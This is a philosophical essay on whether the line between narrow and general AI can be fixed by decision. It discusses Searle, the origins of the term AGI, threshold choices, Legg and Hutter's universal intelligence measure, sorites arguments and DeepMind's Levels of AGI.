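# Where narrow AI ends and general AI begins, and whether people can fix the line by decision

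## What narrow, general, weak and strong AI mean

Narrow AI is software that does one kind of task, or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be competent at most of the cognitive tasks that people can do. These descriptions are too rough to determine whether a given system is narrow or general, and more precise definitions classify the same system differently.

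People have disagreed about whether GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft researchers said that year that it showed "sparks" of AGI (Scientific American, 2024, *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the day could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do, according to Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 a score of 27% on a scale where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 also fell far short of the definition in OpenAI's own charter, which is systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. These judgments differ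 mostly because people used different definitions of AGI, not because they disagreed about what GPT-4 could do.

The pattern recurred when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). An expert in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) replied that nobody had a stable enough definition to judge by, and called the matter "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem".

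### Minds, breadth and performance

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up three distinctions. The oldest is about minds. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because psychologists have to state a hypothesis precisely to write it as a program. He used "strong AI" for the much bolder claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states, and that its program thereby explains how people think. He argued only against strong AI.

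Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape alone. He knows no Chinese, but he becomes so good at following the rules that his written answers to questions look just like a native speaker's. He still understands none of the Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

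Critics at Berkeley answered that the man is only part of a system, which also includes his ledger and scratch paper, and that the whole system does understand Chinese. Searle responded by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand a word. Philosophers have continued to dispute this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions many critical replies.

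Searle's critics argued that it is often "a matter for decision" whether somebody understands something. Searle agreed that there are borderline cases (he understands French less well than English, and German even less well), but he denied that they helped the critics, since his car and his adding machine understand nothing at all. He argued that the boundary between the mental and the nonmental has to be intrinsic to the systems themselves. Otherwise any observer could count people as nonmental and hurricanes as mental. If Searle is right, a committee cannot give a machine a mind by deciding that it has one. This does not rule out a committee deciding what to call AGI, because the term AGI is not about having a mind.

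Narrow and general AI differ in how many kinds of task a system can take on, which is separate from how well it does them. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives other examples of systems that excel at their own task but remain narrow, including Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than any human scientist.

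Whether an AI is strong is also a separate question from whether it is general. The program Searle discussed, by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, answered questions about short stories, such as one in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant. It was about as narrow as AI gets, yet its supporters made the strong claim that it understood the stories. Searle also quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who was willing to say that machines as simple as thermostats have beliefs. A thermostat with beliefs would be strong AI of a sort, even though it performs only one task. Conversely, a system's ability to do most human work doesn't imply that it has a mind.

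Everyday usage ignores most of these distinctions. A reference article from EBSCO, a supplier of library databases, uses "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI and applies it to both chatbots and chess programs. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, equates strong AI with AGI and AGI with superintelligence, an intellect far above the human level in every relevant domain. People who merge these terms may think that arguing a chatbot doesn't really understand also shows it to be narrow, or that showing it can do a great many jobs refutes Searle.

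### Where the word "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives this date in the notes to its briefing *AGI*. Gubrud worried about an arms race involving fully automated factories and armies, so he defined AGI by its ability to replace people. It would rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that such systems need not be "conscious". He also thought a computer that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably exceed human capability from the start, because it would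 work without getting tired and have direct access to databases and fast arithmetic.

Hardly anyone adopted the term. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel says he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after he had begun to spread the phrase. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense", as he put it in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote to friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005. A workshop followed in 2006, and a regular conference series began in 2008.

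The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel rejected "strong AI" partly because Searle had given the phrase another meaning, and partly because its natural opposite, "weak", seemed too dismissive of Deep Blue. Goertzel's paraphrase of Searle is loose. He describes strong AI as the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind should be credited with one, whereas Searle attacked the claim that having the right program is enough for having a mind. Goertzel also had reservations about the new term, because he thought no real system would ever be totally general, although some are more general than others.

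From early on, when no general system existed, people used the word to classify researchers as well as systems. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had become too focused on single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that separated colleagues doing meaningful research from everybody else.

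OpenAI then gave the term its best-known definition in its charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on 10 April 2018. The charter defines the term as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this wording, a system must do better than people, not just match them, and must work without a person steering it at every step. Physical jobs seem to count, because the charter makes no exception for them, but work nobody would pay for doesn't. A system could also change the list of tasks it is judged on. Work that machines come to do for almost nothing may stop being economically valuable, or at least lose most of its price, and people may start paying for things that are not yet jobs.

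OpenAI has not defined AGI consistently. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, the company described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a description that does not mention work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by the chief executive on 26 April, keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it.

### The choices inside a threshold

To turn a phrase like these into a line that a tester could apply, somebody has to decide at least five things: what quality to measure, which tasks to measure it on, which people to compare the AI with, how to combine the scores, and what combined score is enough.

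The quality a test is meant to measure is its *construct*, as distinct from the score it produces. For Gubrud and in the OpenAI charter, the construct is the ability to replace human labour. Hendrycks and colleagues use a profile of mental abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model psychologists built from a century of testing people. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, cares about how much a system can learn from how little, and told Musser that a truly intelligent one should not have to devour the entire internet. METR lists proposals based on economic results rather than the machine's abilities, either $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP. No experiment can show that one of these is the right thing to care about.

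Data bear on whether a construct is coherent. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single underlying "g factor". That correlation is the best reason for treating general intelligence as one quantity, but Gary Lupyan and Alison Gopnik both told Scientific American that they reject the idea, and Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. Even if the pattern holds in people, it might not hold in machines. A pocket calculator, for example, excels at arithmetic but can't do other cognitive tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the research on human testing.

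The *task set* has changed over the years, though no discovery about intelligence prompted the changes. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. A later proposal, the "coffee test", required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Mitchell says that as robots went on struggling with objects, common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world, and the term came to cover what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. METR's working definition likewise requires AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months. Researchers can use surveys to find out what people do all day, and statistics to test whether a small sample of tasks predicts performance on the rest, but someone still has to decide whether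 greasing a car belongs in the set.

The next choice is the *reference group*, the people with whom the tester compares the system. Hendrycks and colleagues use the "well-educated adult", METR uses experts, and the OpenAI charter specifies only "humans". A system that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers has reached the human level if the group is adults in general, but not if it is lawyers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, rates the well-educated adult as a highly precise standard because testers can check it against population norms. It also finds that the definition does not settle whether a system must act unprompted or need only perform in response to prompts. Testers can measure how well the members of a group perform, but measurement cannot settle which group to use. Goertzel calls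 the human level "an arbitrary point".

The *aggregation rule* turns many scores into one, and it can affect the result more than the system's performance does. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reworks GPT-4's results in general knowledge, where the model scored 100 in four subjects and 0 in the fifth, culture. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 80. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the fifth root, is much more sensitive to one very low score, and the paper reports it as 6.3. Strictly, it should be 0, because any product that includes zero is zero. Replacing the zero with one millionth of full marks gives 6.3, while one thousandth would give about 25. The rule makes little difference for GPT-5, which scored 50 in culture and 100 in the other subjects, giving an arithmetic mean of 90 and a geometric mean of 87.1.

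The weights given to different abilities are also chosen rather than measured. Hendrycks and colleagues count each of their ten abilities for 10% "to prioritize breadth". Research could show whether a particular weakness, such as poor long-term memory, cripples a system in practice or whether its strengths make up for it. That would be a good argument for one rule over another, but it wouldn't settle how much unevenness to tolerate in a system called general.

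Finally, the *cut-off* is the value at which the label begins to apply. Hendrycks and colleagues set it at 100%, METR at "the vast majority" of tasks, and OpenAI at "most". Data could help a great deal in choosing a cut-off if they showed a gap or a jump in scores, because people would have little reason to dispute a line drawn where no system scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports something similar to a jump on a small scale. ARC Prize tests systems on unfamiliar game-like environments and counts the actions they need. It found that once a leading model has worked out how an environment functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Whether anything similar happens across the whole range of human tasks is unknown. If scores rise without a gap or a jump, any cut-off between "some" and "all" will be only slightly easier to justify than the values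 near it.

### Measuring, agreeing and declaring

Drawing a line can involve measurement, convention and declaration, and a driving test contains all three. The examiner measures by counting the candidate's faults. The rules define what a fault is, so there is a correct count, and the examiner can get it wrong. The number of faults a candidate may commit and still pass is a convention, a rule that holds because people accept it, although a different rule could have worked. Conventions need not be arbitrary, and accident figures might favour a stricter pass mark. The examiner then makes a declaration by signing the form, which gives the candidate a new status with consequences attached. Because the examiner is authorised to do this, the declaration takes effect even if the count was wrong, at least until someone overturns it.

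Many statements about AGI sound like declarations but are not, because a declaration requires the authority to decide the question. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) quotes one such statement and a reply to it. Three days after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused him of taking over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Huang's post bound nobody, and it was also hard to check as a measurement because it didn't state a definition.

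There are three possible answers to whether people can fix the line by decision. The first is that they can't, because the line already exists for them to find. Agüera y Arcas comes close to this view. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a model that masters it can go on to an indefinite range of other tasks. On that view, mastering language was a real change, whatever people agree to call what came before and after it. Musser points out that humans are a difficult case for this argument, because brain damage can take away a person's language and leave their mathematics and chess intact. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't so cleanly separated in language models.

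The opposite answer is that there is nothing to find because, as Gopnik argues, general intelligence does not exist. If that is right, a scale of general intelligence would measure nothing in particular, and "AGI" would be a label that people apply for reasons of their own.

The remaining answer is that people measure where a system falls on a scale and decide where on that scale the label starts. Goertzel's remark that some systems are more general than others and the driving test both fit this answer best. I think most readers will find it the most natural of the three, but it assumes that people already agree on the scale. Two panels could have the same test results and still disagree about whether high scores in other abilities make up for a zero in one. They would then be using different scales before either had proposed a cut-off.

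## Arguments that the line is a convention, and the replies

The line between narrow and general AI can be a convention only if the facts about AI systems don't determine where it falls. There are several arguments that they don't. If sound, some would show only that the facts leave the line's exact position undetermined, while others would show the same of the whole scale from narrow to general.

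### One task at a time

Take grains of rice away from a heap, one by one. Removing a single grain never seems to make the difference between a heap and no heap. Yet removing most of them obviously does, and as *Vagueness*, a chapter for a handbook on the philosophy of language, points out, a big change is only a lot of small changes chained together. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. A version for AI starts with a list of 1,000 cognitive tasks and a system that learns them one at a time:

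1. A system that can do only one of the tasks is narrow.
2. If a system is narrow, learning one more task does not make it general.
3. So a system that can do all 1,000 tasks is narrow.

Both premises look true, but the conclusion is absurd. The puzzle remains even though real models gain many abilities in a single training run, because the series only has to be possible to construct, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*. People who think the line is a convention can argue from the same series. If no single task makes a system general, they can say, then nothing about the systems determines where the line goes, and anyone who puts it at 700 tasks has made a choice.

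Epistemicists reply that the second premise is false. They argue that since the series starts with a narrow system and ends with a general one, classical logic requires a step where one more task makes the difference. Perhaps a system with 613 tasks is narrow and one with 614 is general, though nobody can ever know that this is the number. Chrysippus held this view in ancient Greece, and Roy Sorensen and Timothy Williamson have developed it more recently. The view is hard to believe. *Knowledge and Vagueness* notes that the same reasoning commits epistemicists to a first human being, and that anthropologists object that there is no sharp natural line there and speakers never added an artificial one.

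If epistemicists are right, the argument for convention fails, because a line can exist even if nobody can find it. But their view doesn't help anyone who has to apply the term. A contract can't depend on a threshold that nobody can know, so lawyers would still have to choose one, and it would almost certainly differ from the true one.

Supervaluationists say instead that "general" has many admissible lines, meaning lines that respect everything competent speakers already agree on, and that none of these is privileged. A statement is true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. A pocket calculator is narrow on every admissible line, and a system that can do all 1,000 tasks is general on every one. If the admissible lines run from 600 tasks to 900, it is neither true nor false that a system that can do 700 is general. Oddly, "some task makes the difference" is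 true, because each admissible line has such a task, even though no particular task makes the difference on every line.

On this view, the conventionalist is mostly right, but people can't put the line just anywhere. A committee is free to set the threshold at 650 or 850. If it chose two, a calculator that also played chess would count as general, and the committee would have given the word a new meaning instead of making the old one precise.

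Some unclear cases can be settled by inquiry, without a decision about where to draw the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes cases that are unclear only relative to some method of settling them from absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry could settle. Whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him is an absolute borderline case, because knowing more anatomy wouldn't answer the question. Most disputes about whether a new model is general begin as the first kind, because nobody has yet tested the model on enough tasks. Only the cases that remain unclear after testing are candidates for being settled by convention.

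A vague edge doesn't abolish a real difference. Nobody can say at which second night begins, but midnight is clearly night. So the sorites argument applies only to systems in the middle of the range, and the choice of line matters more the longer systems stay there. If developers get from 600 tasks to 900 in four months, two committees that draw the line at different points in that range will announce general AI at most four months apart. If it takes fifteen years, the choice could decide whether a law applies to several generations of products.

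A convention can also follow a natural gap. The Celsius scale puts zero at the point where water freezes. The number is a convention, and Fahrenheit uses 32 instead, but water would freeze at that temperature even if nobody had ever made a thermometer. AI might have a similar gap if a few abilities make many others possible. A system that learned to teach itself from manuals might go from 400 tasks to 950 almost at once. But this reply works only if the scale used to measure AI shows the gap. If all the new abilities depend on reading, a scale that gives reading very little weight will show only a small step.

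### Weighing the tasks

Suppose that system A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three tasks, and system B scores 0.6 on all three. If the tasks count equally, A averages 0.63 and B averages 0.60. If the third task counts for half and the others for a quarter each, A falls to 0.50 while B stays at 0.60. B overtakes A when the third task's weight passes 0.375. With a cut-off of 0.62, A would count as general under the equal weights, but neither system would under the unequal ones.

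The argument for convention is that a system's place on the scale depends on the weights, and no fact about the systems determines the weights, so somebody has to choose them. The natural reply is to look for weights that nobody has to choose.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to get them from mathematics. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment can be any game, test or problem that sends the agent observations and rewards. Their formula is:

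Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves its weight in the sum, so an environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about a millionth.

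Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but people don't usually consider 58 the intelligent answer. Intelligent agents expect simple patterns, so Legg and Hutter want a measure that gives them higher scores, on average, for doing so.

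The formula handles the obvious cases well. Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and the machine is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter show that it would rank below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. They are unsure where people would rank, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

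The difficulty is that K, the length of the shortest program for an environment, depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the program, much as a thought can take one word in one language and a whole sentence in another. Legg and Hutter answer that the choice of machine hardly matters. Any such machine can imitate any other with a translating program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, and for reasonable machines that number is small. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 10 bits can multiply an environment's weight by 1,024.

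Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. In one example, an agent that starts with action α gets the full reward forever, and one that starts with action β gets nothing forever. They then choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the total. Every agent that starts with α now scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with β scores below 0.001, however clever it is otherwise. Using similar constructions, they prove that any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, gets arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score when it is scored on its own reference machine, but it can score close to the bottom on another.

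Hutter co-authored both the measure and its most damaging criticism. He and Leike explain why prediction avoids this problem. A program that only predicts a sequence soon receives data that reveal its mistakes, so a bad reference machine causes only a limited number of errors. But an agent that starts with the false assumption that some action leads to a permanently bad outcome never tries that action, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the assumption.

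A defender of the measure can say that these reference machines are contrived to produce silly results, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are "unnatural". The defender then has to say what a natural machine is, and the best-known attempt failed. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily each one simulates the others, and found that the calculation does not converge. The defender could instead admit only machines that need a short translating program to and from some standard computer, but then somebody has to choose that computer. This rule might not even exclude the contrived machines. By Leike and Hutter's own estimates, one that favours "do nothing" to within a thousandth needs a program of only about 10 bits to imitate the standard machine, and the program for the other direction is fairly short when the favoured policy is simple.

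*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula's weights.

A better reply to the weighting argument is that some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If system C scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.7, it beats both A and B under every weighting, so calling it the most able of the three involves no convention. This reply works for a short list of tasks but fails for the vast range of environments in the Legg–Hutter formula, where no policy beats another in every environment, as Leike and Hutter prove. Whenever two policies differ in a way that affects their rewards, one can build an environment that leads to the point where their actions diverge and then rewards the policy that was behind. So people can make comparisons that don't depend on weights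 only after they have settled on a limited set of tasks.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns the weighting argument into a general claim. Majumdar defines a system as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution for how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Given these, the system must meet nine conditions. One is breadth, which requires the system to reach a set score on a randomly drawn task with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. Others concern learning, combining skills, using tools and keeping to constraints. Majumdar concludes that a claim that AGI has arrived, or will arrive in a given year, is undefined rather than false if it doesn't name a distribution.

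Much of this follows from the definition alone, because if "AGI" is defined relative to a distribution, the verdict can change with the distribution. The proof takes one task that a system does well and one that it does badly, and compares a world containing only the first with a world containing only the second. Nobody would use either world to test generality. The proof also treats all nine conditions as minimum scores, although one requires that practice on earlier tasks improve performance on later ones.

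Two further theorems prove less than Majumdar says. One is meant to show that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status, but the proof needs a change larger than δ, the failure rate the definition tolerates. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%, the mix has to shift by at least four percentage points before the system falls short on breadth. Only a system already near the limit is as fragile as Majumdar suggests, and that is true of any pass mark. The other theorem is that no system can be robust against every kind of disturbance. The last step of its proof requires 1 to be no greater than 1 − δ, which holds only if the definition tolerates no failures.

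Majumdar's most useful result supports the opposite conclusion. For a finite list of tasks, a system's worst average over all possible weightings equals its lowest score on any single task. Majumdar takes this to rule out AGI that is independent of the distribution, but it also implies that a system passes under every weighting exactly when its lowest score clears the cut-off. System B scores 0.6 under every weighting, so it always passes a cut-off of 0.55, while whether System A passes depends on the weights. The weights also make no difference to which systems pass the 100% cut-off that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. Only full marks in all ten abilities average out at 100%, so counting each ability for 10% affects scores below the cut-off but not which systems reach it.

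Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can certify AGI. The theorem is that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. This limits measurement, but it would not make the line a convention. The theorem also rules out only a certifier that is never wrong about any possible program, while someone testing one system on a few thousand tasks needs only a good estimate.

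### Whether people are general

Testers usually choose tasks and weights with people in mind, because people are the standard example of general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, denies that people are general at all. They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, which is why people find walking easy and chess hard, while for computers it is the other way round. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, but programs that are not especially difficult to write play much better, so he is good at chess only by comparison with other people. Bats and other animals can navigate by echolocation, which people can't do well. If people are specialists, a system that matches them has one particular set of abilities,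 and calling that set "general" is circular, because it defines generality in human terms and then uses people as the model of it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and add that even if it were true, people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They think people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

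That argument seems right, but it holds "general" to a standard that nothing could meet. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every problem. If "general" means good at everything computable, no person or machine is general, and the word can't distinguish between them. People normally use the word comparatively. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it. Kasparov is more general than Deep Blue in this sense, whether or not he is general without qualification.

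So the argument counts against treating the human level as a natural end point, but not against differences in breadth. A cut-off there reflects people's interest in whether AI will replace or help them, which may be a good reason for it. Goldfeder and colleagues would prefer to aim for a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people can do, and can also do tasks that people have no skill at. They think the speed of learning new tasks is a clear measure of progress. But one system may learn languages quickly and laboratory work slowly, and another the reverse, so someone still has to decide how to weight the tasks, as well as which ones count as important.

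### Values inside the word

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described what he called essentially contested concepts, such as democracy and art. People who understand these words still disagree about how to apply them, because the words praise as well as describe. Calling a country a democracy partly commends it, so people with different political ideals will want different countries to qualify, and more facts about the countries won't settle the disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies this idea to AGI, arguing that "intelligence" is a term of praise, that it has many parts that people rank differently, and that rival groups know it is contested and use that to their advantage. If so, evidence about what AI systems can do won't by itself end the disagreement over AGI.

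The fit is incomplete because Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a common exemplar, an original case they are all trying to live up to, and the paper leaves open whether AGI has one. Goldfeder and colleagues reject even the obvious candidate, a human being, which suggests that some people arguing about AGI mean different concepts and could end their dispute by using different words.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, give the fullest account of how values get into the definitions. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. Anyone who sets the boundaries of intelligence, or of AGI, therefore has to decide which behaviour is desirable. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, for instance, wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the models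 were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the essay thereby ranks arithmetic and accuracy as less important, without giving a reason.

Some of the choices involved in defining general AI are easy to miss. Most definitions compare a machine with one person, though Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, also compares machines with the combined problem-solving capacity of humanity. Most also treat intelligence as skill in reaching goals, whatever the goals are. Under a different definition, an intelligent system would also have to judge which goals are worth pursuing, and might refuse the ones it was given. A company that wants obedient products and a philosopher who thinks wisdom is part of intelligence could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the system lacked anything that general intelligence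 requires.

Even wanting a shared vocabulary involves values. People want common definitions of AGI to compare models, measure progress and assess risks, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a single definition would be best for all of these. Someone worried about extinction would want the definition to focus on different abilities than someone worried about harms AI already causes.

These arguments make a good case that drawing the line involves value judgments. It doesn't follow that whoever makes those judgments can decide the results. Health is a thick concept too, and a doctor can still be wrong about whether a leg is broken. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn against settling open empirical questions by definition. For example, researchers have to find out whether a machine needs humanlike processes to get humanlike results, and a definition that requires such processes would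 only obscure the question.

It doesn't follow that the line is a convention, either. Driving on the left is a convention because driving on the right would have served just as well, and nearly everyone is happy to follow the local rule. People who disagree about values don't think the other side's rule would serve just as well. A trade unionist who wants AGI defined by its effect on jobs would regard a definition based on puzzle-solving as a mistake or an evasion. A convention also needs general acceptance of one rule, which people should not expect if Gallie's account fits. They can still vote on a rule or sign a contract that contains one, but those who wanted a different rule will obey it without thinking it draws the line in the right place.

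### Changing the word and conferring a status

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to be worth discussing, and proposed a conversational test, the imitation game, in its place. His prediction suggests a further argument that the line is a convention. The meaning of "general" depends on how people use the word, and usage can change, so a machine that isn't general today could become general next year without any change to the machine itself.

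The premises are true, but the conclusion confuses a sentence with what it is about. If everyone started to call pocket calculators general, the sentence "calculators are general" would become true because the word's meaning had changed, but calculators would still only do arithmetic. Turing's prediction also covers both changes in what words mean and changes in what people know. People stopped calling whales fish after they learned more about whales, so that change in usage reflected a discovery. Astronomers' decision about Pluto is harder to classify. One way to tell the two kinds of change apart is to ask whether earlier speakers would have accepted the new usage if they had seen the new evidence. By that test, the slow disappearance of physical tasks from definitions of AGI was mostly a change in the word's meaning, since Minsky would still have asked for a machine that could grease a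 car.

Some things, though, are true because people accept that they are. In his later work on social institutions, Searle analysed such cases with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Printed paper counts as money in a country because the people there collectively accept it as money. If they stopped accepting it, the same paper would no longer be money. On this model, a system counts as general AI when the right people accept that it does, so those people decide where the line falls.

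The comparison with money fits "AGI" as a legal status, but not as a description of ability. Money works only if people accept it, but a system that can draft a contract, plan an experiment and repair a database can do so whatever anyone calls it. In a contract or a statute, "AGI" is more like money. If a contract says that certain rights end once a board declares that AGI exists, then the board's vote ends them, and a capable system without the vote does not. Much of the confusion comes from using one word for both. A company can announce AGI in the legal sense and let its customers take this as a claim about ability, and a critic can refute that claim while the legal consequences go ahead.

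The reply that a declaration doesn't change what a system can do is therefore correct about the system in front of the board, but it is less certain to hold over a longer period. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on sociological research which found that once organisations divide up their work and money according to a common standard of measurement, the standard begins to shape what it measures. If a laboratory's funding depends on a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work, its researchers have a reason to put off robotics, and their next systems will fit the definition better than their current ones.

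## Two scales built on human abilities

The most serious attempts to measure how general an AI system is compare it with people. Of the two best-known scales, one ranks a system by the share of skilled people it outperforms, and the other scores it on adapted versions of the tests that psychologists use on people. A tester can apply either scale well or badly, but both also include decisions that their authors could not have settled by testing.

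### Ranking systems by percentile

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the first scale, Levels of AGI, in 2023. They modelled it on the levels of driving automation, which grade cars by how much of the driving they do. They wanted to separate performance from generality, and *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions of both. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance.

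Together these form a grid, with a row for each level of performance and one column each for narrow and general systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the cut-offs for the general column. Across most tasks, a Competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert at the 90th, and a Virtuoso at the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. The Emerging level is below all of these. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was a Virtuoso in the narrow column, while the general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI".

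Even the lowest level has "AGI" in its name, so two people could disagree in 2024 about whether AGI existed and both be right, if one meant Emerging AGI and the other Competent AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts having several levels as a strength, because it is harder to shift five thresholds than one. The framework also grades autonomy on a third axis, which makes clear whether a system must act unsupervised to reach a given level. But a lawyer or regulator who needs a yes-or-no answer still has to choose which level counts as AGI.

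The percentiles depend on who counts as a skilled adult. A hypothetical town has 1,000 adults, of whom 100 can program and 20 do it for a living. An AI system programs better than 70 of the 100, but worse than all the professionals. Among programmers it is at the 70th percentile, which makes it Competent. Among professionals it ranks last, so it isn't Competent. Among all adults it is better than 970 out of 1,000, because 900 of them can't program at all, and that makes it Expert. DeepMind's wording rules out the comparison with all adults, but is consistent with either of the other two.

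"Most tasks" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile on 80% of tasks, the 90th on 55% and the 99th on 15%. If "most" means more than half, the system is Expert AGI. If it means at least three-quarters, the system is only Competent, and if it means at least nine-tenths, the system is Emerging. The percentages also depend on how the tester divides up human work, since drafting contracts could count as one task or fifty.

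*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the step from percentiles to levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Those decisions, along with certification, therefore remain tied to DeepMind, which builds some of the systems testers would want to grade.

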